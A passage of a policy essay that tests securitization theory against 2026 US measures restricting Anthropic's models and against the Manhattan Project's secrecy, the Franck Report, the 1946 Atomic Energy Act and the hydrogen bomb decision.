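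Anthropic objected that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem. After reviewing a report that it believed was behind the order, the company said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. The order did not cover those models. Days before the order, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch, The Irish Times reported. The approval does not make the order unreasonable, since a regulator may learn of a fault after approving a product. But the regulator would normally name the fault and act on every product that has it.

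Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the problem, because it kept allied governments from using the models just when they needed them for defence. Officials may have chosen it because it was the power available to them; the voluntary review that Trump had ordered ten days earlier gave them no way to stop a release.

The order went beyond the usual use of export controls, though it had some precedent. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in August 2022 when it required Nvidia to get licences to send its best AI chips to China and Russia. The letter to Anthropic, however, treated all foreign countries alike and applied to a product already in use. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on agency procedure, so Anthropic could not have used several of the arguments it won with in California.

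### Discretion without published criteria or a prior hearing

On the evidence so far, the measures against Anthropic fall into different categories:

| Measure | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI from another supplier | Ordinary use of a power | Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its vendors |
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Broke a rule, according to Lin | Retaliation for speech, without notice |
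| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Broke a rule | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Broke a rule, according to Lin | Officials skipped required steps |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | Stretched a power | The Pentagon treated open contract terms as "manipulation" |
| Export directive | Stretched a power | A licence rule for one company's released models, covering all foreigners |

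Higher courts could still change the middle entries. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's view, the exclusion under the 2018 act will also count as a rule violation.

The designation and the directive worked in opposite directions. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the armed forces could use AI, while Lutnick restricted who could use it. Governments can therefore use exceptional powers to slow AI down or speed it up, and someone who cares only about the pace might welcome one measure and condemn the other.

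In both cases, though, officials acted without a published standard or a prior hearing. The laws on supply chain risk define such risk, but vendors could not have learned from them which contract terms the Pentagon would consider dangerous. The Commerce Department had not published any test that Fable failed. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, but no chance to answer the claim that it might sabotage its own product. According to a person close to the company, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and no detailed account of its concerns.

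A hearing would probably have helped. Anthropic could have explained to the Pentagon that it cannot switch Claude off in the field. In June, officials could have tested rival models for the same weakness before singling out one company.

The case for acting first is much stronger for the export directive than for the designation. If criminals can use a model to break into a bank, a delay for legal correspondence gives them time to do it. No comparable emergency explains the designation, since the Pentagon had used Claude under the same restrictions for about two years and planned to keep using it for up to six more months.

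Without a published standard, it is also hard to tell caution from favouritism. The administration said the June order was unrelated to its earlier quarrel with Anthropic, but Hegseth linked the two in a post, writing that each passing day proved his department had been right to expel the company. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Defense One that the government must be able to block dangerous models in extraordinary situations, but he thought this order did not meet the standard of a "clear, rules-based process" applied consistently across the industry.

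Some members of Congress want to write such a blocking power into law. Until they do, a company cannot be sure that passing the government's tests will keep officials from blocking a release. It therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with those officials and to hesitate to criticize them in public.

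## The original Manhattan Project as a test of the theory

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could not publish their objections to government decisions or challenge them in court, as an AI company can today. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that ran the work from 1942. The 2024 proposals for an AGI project invoke it as their model, and it is a useful test of securitization theory because most of its records are now open. If Wæver was right, a claim that survival was at stake should have moved decisions into a small circle and let that circle judge the limits of its own powers. This is an easy test to pass in the middle of a world war. The period after 1945 is a harder test because much of the secrecy remained even though the war was over.

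### Who could know, and who could object

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. In March 1939 Leo Szilard and Edward Teller met Enrico Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that Fermi wanted to publish but accepted that the other two had outvoted him. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, quotes accounts of the same dispute to argue that AI companies should guard their research.

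The case for secrecy against Germany was good. Fermi withheld his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably mattered, though Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in 1940, which the Germans seem not to have noticed.

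The Army then added compartmentalization, the rule that people may learn only what their own job requires. At its peak the project employed over 125,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to make a bomb and so could not object to it. Physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, could discuss the science fairly freely among themselves. But President Roosevelt had reserved policy for a few senior officials in 1941, and Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians had.

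Objectors could be effective only if they knew about the bomb and someone in power would listen to them. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about it, because the War Department hid the project's money in larger budgets and told only a few congressional leaders, in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, dropped an inquiry into one of the project's plants in 1943 because the secretary of war asked him to. He received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

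*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. In 1944, the head of the Soviet bomb programme was reading about 3,000 pages of stolen documents, while most members of Congress had never heard of the project. This outcome fits the paper's argument, but it is weak evidence of what the leaders intended, because a spy needs only one willing source.

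The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was famous enough to meet with both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the bomb before using it. Churchill refused, and in September the two leaders signed a note that called for enquiries into whether Bohr was leaking secrets. Joseph Rotblat, another physicist, left Los Alamos later that year because Germany was evidently not close to a bomb. He agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so they never heard the argument that the project's original justification was gone.

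### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 a group of about eight physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who later led Los Alamos. Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat more nitrogen and make it fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

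Hans Bethe, another of the group, did the first check. A fire of this kind can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, mainly as radiation from hot electrons. Bethe found it extremely unlikely that the nitrogen nuclei would react. Emil Konopinski and Teller later made a fuller calculation, assuming the worst wherever they were unsure of the physics. In the version they wrote up with a colleague in 1946, the air always lost more energy than it gained. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could produce. They thought it unreasonable to expect a runaway fire, but still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

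In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" but praised Teller for raising it. He said that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he had approved the first test after putting the odds of catastrophe at slightly under one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood and that there had been no chance at all. It is therefore unclear what risk, if any, Compton, the responsible official, thought he was accepting on everyone's behalf.

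The episode counts against the simplest worry about security framing, that people in a race will ignore a catastrophic danger. These physicists were racing Germany, but they stopped to check and got the right answer. Ord objects that nobody outside the project reviewed the work, and that the reviewers inside it wanted the bomb to succeed. Los Alamos scientists later miscalculated the yield of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. They predicted 5 megatons, and it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Ord suggests that the wartime leaders could have asked a second team to work on the ignition problem separately, or told a group to make the strongest case against proceeding. They could have done either without telling anyone new about the project.

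More checking would not have settled how small a chance of destroying the world is acceptable. That is a political question, and neither Bethe's account nor Ord's describes anyone raising it with officials above Compton. In Germany, a similar question reached the country's leaders. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

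### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The scientists' best-known objections came very late. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Compton briefed the staff of the project's Chicago laboratory the next day, and seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a reply by June 11.

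In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics. They expected an arms race after that unless countries agreed on international control. Such an agreement would need trust, which they thought a surprise attack on Japan might destroy. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. In their view, the United States could still use it against Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

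The Franck Report also addressed officials who thought international control was hopeless. If they were right, it argued, even a demonstration should be delayed, so that other countries would start later and without knowing that a bomb could work. It estimated that rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, although spying had probably saved it a year or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the American monopoly to last much longer.

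Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. Compton attached a note pointing out that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save. The question of a demonstration went to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, whose members were the physicists Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls this panel the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. The panel looked at several options and reluctantly decided that none would make Japan surrender. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice.

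Competent people did consider the Franck Report's main proposal, but only after the committee had reached its conclusion. They gave less attention to the argument about the public. The Franck Report questioned whether Americans would support such an attack if they knew what the weapon did, and cited polls in which the public opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war. The panel had the much narrower task of judging whether a demonstration would work.

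Szilard, one of the seven, tried again with a petition to Truman dated July 17, which 69 colleagues also signed. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to weigh the danger of an arms race first. Ord writes that the petition went through James Byrnes, who opposed it, but he seems to confuse it with a memorandum that Szilard had taken to Byrnes in May, shortly before Byrnes became secretary of state. Compton sent the petition up through the Army, and Groves kept it until August 1, then passed it to the secretary of war's office five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was in Germany at the time and almost certainly never saw it.

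The May meeting shows a less obvious danger of hiding a project from a legislature. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what the country had got for its two billion dollars. Congress had never openly debated the spending, and its expected anger was now a reason to use the weapon.

Better channels might not have changed the decision. The scientists disagreed among themselves, and Teller thought using a bomb in war might frighten people into keeping the peace afterwards. But Truman decided without hearing some of the people who knew most about the weapon, and the Army went on controlling what they could say. Ord reports that Groves moved against Szilard and fired many of the petition's signatories. After the war the Army told Szilard the petition was secret, so he could not publish it. Officials released the Franck Report in early 1946 with a censor's changes. The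 original said that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". The censor changed this to a remark about military tactics, removing the point about who should decide.

### Civilian control and secrecy by default

Once the war ended, the scientists could make their case to the public. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, to put atomic energy under a part-time commission. The bill would have let military officers run the commission's daily work and imposed long prison sentences for breaking its secrecy rules. May planned to finish the House hearings in a single day. Scientists from the project's laboratories, who could now admit what they had worked on, organized against the bill, travelled to Washington and talked to anyone who would listen. May had to reopen the hearings, and Szilard testified.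 Truman withdrew his support, and the bill failed.

Senator Brien McMahon then proposed a full-time civilian commission. After months of hearings, Congress passed an amended version of his bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The president would appoint five civilian commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and a joint committee of Congress would oversee their work. This was a considerable return to ordinary politics for a subject that almost no legislator had been allowed to discuss a year earlier.

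The rules on information became more restrictive as the bill moved through Congress. McMahon's original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and by the time the Act passed, the section was about "control". It created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for power. A document is ordinarily open until an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed and stayed secret unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Someone who disclosed it to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

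Even the members of Congress who voted to stop sharing information about atomic weapons with other countries, including Britain, did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate on these weapons. McMahon later said that he regretted this.

The Act is hard to place on the Copenhagen School's scale, which separates ordinary politics from securitized issues. Congress passed it by the usual procedure, with hearings and recorded votes, but it made an unusual kind of secrecy permanent. An exception that began with a wartime president's order became the rule, and officials no longer had to claim an emergency to keep nuclear information secret.

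### The secret advice of 1949

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials then had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super", which might be a thousand times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. All eight members at the October meeting opposed an all-out effort to develop it. They gave their reasons in two opinions, which they attached to the report but described as "not a part of it".

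Six members of the General Advisory Committee wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the dangers to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviet Union responded, but they called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the bomb to make a public statement of policy.

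These advisers spoke frankly despite the secrecy. They had clearances and direct access to the commission, and they made moral arguments that few civil servants would put in writing. They also spoke on behalf of humanity, though their document was secret and written for one national government.

The divided commissioners told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". They usually decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Defense Department, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman asked three senior officials to advise him. One of them, the commission's chairman David Lilienthal, recorded in his diary that their final meeting on January 31, 1950, lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.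 He announced it the same day.

The public knew that officials were considering a hydrogen bomb, mainly because Senator Johnson had let it slip on television in November. But people outside the government could not read the case against it. The following spring, the Atomic Energy Commission had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because it objected to details in Hans Bethe's article on the bomb.

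The advice later harmed Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, a government lawyer got him to agree that the opinion he signed had opposed the hydrogen bomb programme itself, not only a crash effort. Time printed the exchange in *The Oppenheimer Case*. The hearing board called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and he lost his clearance, which was a clear warning to later advisers. Americans could not read the full advice until about 25 years after Truman rejected it, when officials declassified the report. The physicist Herbert York published *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* soon afterwards, in 1975.

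### Disagreement over whether the bomb threatened everyone

Truman's question about the Russians put the issue in national terms, although his scientific advisers had written about mankind, as Sears's wider thesis would predict. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, bases its argument about timing on the bomb. At the start, people disagreed about whether the bomb endangered all of humanity and whether the danger called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

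The article treats this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people know least about a technology while it is still easy to control. Wide recognition of the danger did not make it a priority either. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians thought there was a sizable chance of nuclear war and expected it to kill them if it happened. Most still did not name it among their country's biggest problems, partly because they felt they could do nothing about it.

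Secrecy cannot explain all of this disagreement. People argued about the bomb in newspapers, churches and Congress from August 1945 on, and still disagreed. But if the early years are the best time to control a technology, secrecy prevented public debate during most of them. That debate began more than six years after the discovery of fission, when the United States had already built the factories and destroyed two cities.

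### Where the analogy breaks down

The US government was the wartime project's only employer and only customer. The most capable AI models, by contrast, come from private companies. Their staff can resign and explain why, and the companies can sue, as Anthropic did. Groves could have dealt with such an objection by transferring someone or withholding a clearance. Private ownership also hinders deliberation, because a company can keep a dangerous test result to itself without giving a security reason. A government project that absorbed the companies might therefore combine commercial and military secrecy.

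The bomb was also a weapon that nobody outside the project had seen. AI is a commercial product, and Khlaaf and Myers West object to the nuclear comparison partly because AI is a way to automate tasks or support decisions, not itself a weapon. Ordinary users find its faults every day, so they can form a view of its dangers from experience, which no voter could do with the bomb in 1944. Anyone can also download and test an open model. But the public can learn this way only about models that companies have released, so this knowledge would help least with a secret project to build something far more capable.

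Los Alamos appeared on no map, and its scientists and their families lived behind a fence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* uses it as an example of total secrecy and centralized control, and argues that protecting AI models from foreign governments would take unprecedented security. A government could try to build such a place for AI, but the researchers would come from companies and universities, where they would already have published years of work.

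The Manhattan Project's scientists knew very little about their rival. In 1943 some of them began theoretical work on poisoning enemies with radioactive material, mostly because they feared that Germany might be ahead and preparing to do the same. The German programme was in fact far behind. China's AI companies, by contrast, sell products and publish papers, so outsiders can check at least part of a claim that China is about to win, and the public can debate the race while it is still going on. Ord considers the fact that a bomb could work one of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets. The Soviet Union learned this for certain from Hiroshima and responded by expanding its own programme. The wartime case for secrecy is weaker for AI, because the rival is already competing and has its own working models to learn from.

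## Whether the framing causes these effects

The Manhattan Project was secret partly because officials believed that survival was at stake and partly because it was building a bomb, which any government would want to hide. Both causes are also present in AI policy. Officials were calling AI a security matter while models were becoming able to break into computer systems, so secrecy and executive discretion might have followed even without that label.

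### What the causal claim says

The claim is that the same AI capabilities would have received a more open review without the security framing. A review is open if outsiders can read the rules, see the main results and contest a decision. The comparison must hold capabilities constant, because a weaker model might get a gentler review under any framing.

The claim depends on the assumption that some review would have happened anyway, which is doubtful for Executive Order 14409. The Trump administration had little interest in AI safety and revived the order because it feared cyberattacks, so the likely alternative to the order's closed review was no new review. The claim is easier to apply to CAISI, the civilian testing office, which was already examining models and publishing its assessments before the order.

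It is also unclear how security framing would have this effect. The political scientists Goddard and Krebs argue that securitization theory is presented as a causal account but leaves its mechanisms obscure. A security claim might frighten people, persuade them, or silence opponents who don't want to look weak. These mechanisms would leave different evidence, since officials persuaded by the claim would repeat it in private, while those silenced by it would privately disagree.

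A claim can also matter when nobody believes it, because some laws give officials extra powers once they cite national security.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that states take control of dangerous technology whatever anyone says about it. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart 2026) quotes someone from the national security world: "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The timing supports this explanation. American politicians had talked about a race with China for years, mostly while loosening regulation, but two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, its hacking model, Trump ordered a classified test of hacking ability.

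The models themselves changed less suddenly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, their cyber capabilities followed a long-standing trend, without an unexpected jump. The forum is an industry body and has some reason to make its members' products sound unsurprising. A gradual rise can also cause an abrupt response once it passes a threshold, but someone has to notice the danger and report it. According to Lawfare, companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure, and officials then signaled interest in acting. Those warnings were security claims as well as reports of fact.

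Capability alone may not explain which models the government restricts. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos but not GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Fable and Mythos were unavailable for 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart writes that Anthropic has been vague about what changed technically. The agreement may have included a better safeguard, but much of it concerned the company's relationship with the government.

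Capability also explains the testing better than the secrecy. The European Union's AI Office may evaluate many of the same models, but a published law sets out its powers to demand documents, run tests and bring in independent experts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the contrast with America's classified threshold "arguably the heart of the matter". The comparison is imperfect because the EU wrote its law before Mythos existed and has no equivalent of the NSA. RUSI also notes that AI labs hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so published powers may not produce a better review.

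Another explanation is that companies use security language to avoid regulation. Abiri found such language throughout the industry's 2025 submissions to the White House. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets served national security best. If this explanation is right, companies will talk more about security when binding rules are likely, and lighter rules will follow. The cancelled signing in May 2026 fits this pattern well. Officials also use security to argue against regulation. Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director* that the director cited competition with China and warned against overregulation in October. But a corporate effort to avoid regulation cannot explain why the government then used security powers against a leading American company.

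Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) offers an explanation in which the framing does play a part. Anthropic and other labs had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and the government could reply that no private company should control anything so powerful. That is ironic, but the Pentagon's main complaint was that a vendor wanted a veto over how the armed forces used its product. That complaint doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison, and the Pentagon could have made it to a company that sold radar sets.

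Hostility toward Anthropic explains more of what happened to it than the security framing does. RANE's *Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban Puts U.S. AI Lead at Risk* (2026) reports that Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that the Pentagon's top research official called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a God-complex". The stated reason for acting against Anthropic also fitted poorly. CEPA's *Setting AI Rules of Engagement* points out that Washington had acted against Huawei and Kaspersky because foreign governments could make them help spies, a risk that does not apply to Anthropic.

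This explanation predicts that officials would treat a friendlier company more gently in the same position. It does not explain the request to pause cryptography research, because Anthropic's competitors received it too. A general dislike of regulation accounts for the weakness of the June order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the shortened review period as a probable compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and those worried about innovation.

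The framing still matters despite the hostility. The supply chain laws let officials shut Anthropic out of federal contracts without the usual debarment procedure, so the security label probably did make the process less open. The label worked as a legal category, and its effect did not depend on convincing the public.

Agency habits may also explain the secrecy. The NSA works in secret by default, so it would probably classify its tests however AI was framed. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* adds that governments are the only legitimate actors with an incentive to find software flaws, hide them and exploit them. If habit explains the secrecy, a civilian office should be more open than the NSA. CAISI, a civilian office, was more open, but the administration stopped it from publishing. White House offices, as well as the NSA, have kept the review framework from the public.

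The NSA's habits cannot explain why it got the job. If officials chose it because they thought of AI as a security problem, the framing had its effect through those habits. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, worry about choices of this kind, in which "cybersecurity" replaces reasoning about policy.

The lack of suitable law may matter as much as any of these motives. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) blames poor governance for the dispute. If that is right, officials who face a new problem without rules for it will use whatever powers they have. This would explain why a contract dispute and a suspected software flaw both led to improvised restrictions.

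### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

Policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025) that people who treat the securitization of AI as inevitable help to bring it about. He uses "securitization" more broadly than the Copenhagen School does. In his usage, AI becomes more securitized whenever control over it moves from civilian and commercial circles to national security circles, whether or not anyone breaks a rule.

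Leicht argued that this was not inevitable, since little of it had happened yet. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and it did not seem to be hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese Communist Party was much less involved in China's AI labs than in its military contractors.

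Leicht also saw obstacles to a rapid change. Governments had to pay for the atomic bomb, but customers and investors were already paying for AI. Competition between American labs was producing quick progress, which a government takeover could disrupt. AI's commercial uses were also closer than its military ones, because armed forces need more reliable systems. A takeover would be expensive and would anger the technology investors in Trump's coalition. He noted that computers and the internet had become strategically vital while remaining mostly privately owned.

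Several groups nonetheless had reasons to predict securitization. Leading developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, defence technology firms wanted contracts, and safety advocates needed an argument that Republicans would accept. Other people then changed their plans because they expected securitization, which made it more likely. Leicht joked about rushing to rename the safety institute a month after Britain had renamed its own.

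The events of 2026 support parts of this argument. The leading labs are still private, and the investors Leicht expected to resist did so, since David Sacks's call helped stop the May draft. But by Leicht's broad definition, AI became much more securitized within a few months. He had acknowledged that an external shock could overcome the obstacles, and Mythos seems to have been such a shock. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's judgment that no government had previously blocked a model customers were already using.

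It is harder to show that the prophecy helped cause this. As far as is known, the model came first, then the company warnings, then the officials' concern, and there is no good evidence that the officials were following Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Leicht's mechanism fits people outside government better. RUSI observes that independent evaluators of AI models have been moving their work towards national security bodies, the kind of anticipation Leicht described. These moves could have affected the form of the government's response by making security agencies the obvious place to find expertise.

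By June 2026 Leicht was stressing material facts himself. He told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider its restrictions.

### What material facts can explain

Goddard and Krebs give a good reason to doubt that language is decisive. Foreign policy hawks in Washington insisted for about 25 years that conflict with China was inevitable, but in most American political discourse China remained more of an opportunity than a threat. When the hawks' claim finally began to catch on, they were saying much the same thing as before, so their words alone cannot explain the change. The US military has also repeatedly called climate change a security problem without persuading the hawks who usually defer to it.

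Yet facts do not determine the response either. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) describes a comparison of avian flu policy in Vietnam and Indonesia, where leaders presented the same disease as a threat. Vietnam's centralized state spread the message with little resistance, while Indonesia's decentralized administration repeatedly obstructed the government in Jakarta. Guo and Zhang similarly attribute the differences between American, European and Chinese AI rules to institutions, since all three governments use much the same vocabulary.

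Max (2025) takes a middle position in *High vs. Low AGI*, arguing that framings "do not float free from material conditions". A field is easier to treat as ordinary commerce when it has many participants and frequent everyday dealings, and as a matter of state when a few people make the main decisions. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, because a few companies build models that a vast number of people use. The material facts therefore leave officials some choice in how to treat it, and a security claim can influence that choice.

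### How the theory can seem to explain everything

Securitization theory is not well equipped to settle the question. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka write that scholars still disagree about whether an audience must accept the description of the threat, the proposed response or both, so there are "no clear-cut boundaries" between what counts as securitization and what does not. American officials mostly accept that China is a rival in AI, but only some accept that the rivalry justifies suspending rules. Researchers who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether securitization has succeeded.

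The threshold for calling something securitization is just as unclear. Rinehart writes of the first half of 2026 that "nothing has been formally suspended", although a company's freedom to release a model increasingly depends on secret standards. Someone who looks for broken rules will find less securitization here than someone who, like Leicht, looks at who is in charge.

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, saw that counting new policies would not show that a security claim caused them, because officials might have introduced them anyway. Her own test is whether officials cite the claim to justify their action, though the claim need not be the real cause. Floyd accepts that an official may be insincere and still count as securitizing. By her test, the designation of Anthropic was a successful securitization even if Hegseth's only motive was to punish a critic.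 The test cannot show what officials would have done without the security claim.

Researchers also tend to choose cases of successful securitization, which the theory's founders said interested them most. In *Failed Securitization*, Ruzicka (2019) objects that successes alone cannot support a causal claim, because the same causes may have failed to produce securitization elsewhere. His examples of events that did not lead to securitization include the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Studies of AI have a similar bias when they start from a dramatic restriction and work back to the speeches that preceded it.

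Every outcome can then seem to confirm the theory. In May 2026 a security argument about China helped stop a review. In June a security argument about hackers helped create one, and days later another led to two models being taken off the market. A theory that attributes all three results to "the security framing" has not predicted any of them. To predict them, it would have to specify in advance which kind of security claim leads to which result. RUSI's list of signs of securitization illustrates the problem, because it includes calling AI models "capabilities", a word engineers also use for products nobody considers dangerous.

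Supporters of the theory have two replies. Duck of Minerva's *Do we need a theory of securitization?* defends it as a tool for exposing the power politics behind security claims and returning issues to political debate. That aim is reasonable, but it does not include explaining why secrecy increased. Guzzini's *Securitization as a causal mechanism* (2011) still offers a causal explanation, but a less ambitious one that treats securitization as a mechanism rather than a general law. Security claims could then push towards closed decisions in many cases while industry pressure or the need for a vote pushes the other way. This account fits the evidence on AI better, provided that researchers look for those opposing pressures in advance and not only after a prediction fails.

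### Comparing the cases

The causal claim predicts that stronger security language will go with a less open process. Suppose language counts as strong when officials invoke war, an adversary or survival, and a process counts as open when outsiders can follow it and argue about it before the decision. The cases then divide as follows:

| | Closed process | Open process |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security language | Wartime Manhattan Project; designation of Anthropic; export directive of June 2026 | Truman's 1947 aid request; Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
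| Milder public language | Unpublished review framework; request to pause cryptography research | EU's AI Act |

The Manhattan Project, the two measures against Anthropic and the EU's AI Act fit the prediction, but the other four cases do not. The language about the review framework and the cryptography pause may only seem mild, since officials could have spoken more dramatically in private. Truman's request and the Atomic Energy Act are stronger evidence against the claim, because Congress debated both in public despite strong security language.

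American policy on computer security raises a similar doubt. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka report that officials and experts made many security claims in the 1990s, but that exceptional measures remained rare even after September 11, 2001. One researcher they cite attributes this to the private companies that own much of the infrastructure and prefer ordinary risk management. Private companies also own the leading AI models, but that did not prevent exceptional measures in 2026.

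Whether officials needed a new legislative vote seems to predict openness better than the strength of their language. In the open cases, Truman needed money from Congress, and the Atomic Energy Act and the EU's AI Act were legislation. In the closed cases, officials relied on existing powers, hidden budgets or private requests. This pattern comes from only eight cases, chosen for other reasons, so it needs testing on new ones. The clearinghouse for software flaws already fits the pattern poorly, because the administration needed a vote in Congress but, according to Protect Democracy, had not shown Congress the terms. An open vote can also produce a closed system, as the vote on the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear information.

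A proposal can use strong security language and still call for openness. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI to nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, but it also calls for independent examiners inside companies and published hazard levels that cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks. No government has yet had to maintain these measures during a crisis.

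Britain's testing institute can be compared before and after it was renamed, and its work changed only slightly. A new name alone does not seem to be enough to change the work much when the same staff continue the same tests in the same department.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most helpful evidence would be internal records, such as drafts of the June order and related messages, which could show whether officials considered giving the tests to CAISI and why they chose the NSA. If they wanted the NSA's technical skill and were willing to publish the rules, that skill explains the choice, but the secrecy had another cause. If they rejected a civilian office because they saw AI as a contest with an enemy, the framing affected their decision. Interviews with former officials could also show whether the race argument persuaded their colleagues or only discouraged them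 from objecting.

Two other explanations for the government's decisions are the models' capabilities and hostility or favouritism towards their developers. Researchers could test these by listing the models that the government has reportedly rejected or pulled back alongside comparable models it allowed, with each model's developer and test results. If the government treated equally dangerous models alike, that would support the capability explanation. If a company's relations with the White House predicted the decisions better than its models' test results did, hostility or favouritism would be more likely.

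Experiments could isolate the effect of the wording, though Ruzicka thinks the field has neglected them. Researchers could describe the same model to two groups of congressional staff or civil servants, as a foreign threat to one group and as a faulty product to the other. They could then ask both groups which agency should review the model and what that agency should publish. Similar answers would be evidence against the claim that the framing causes these effects, although people may choose differently in an experiment than in a real emergency.

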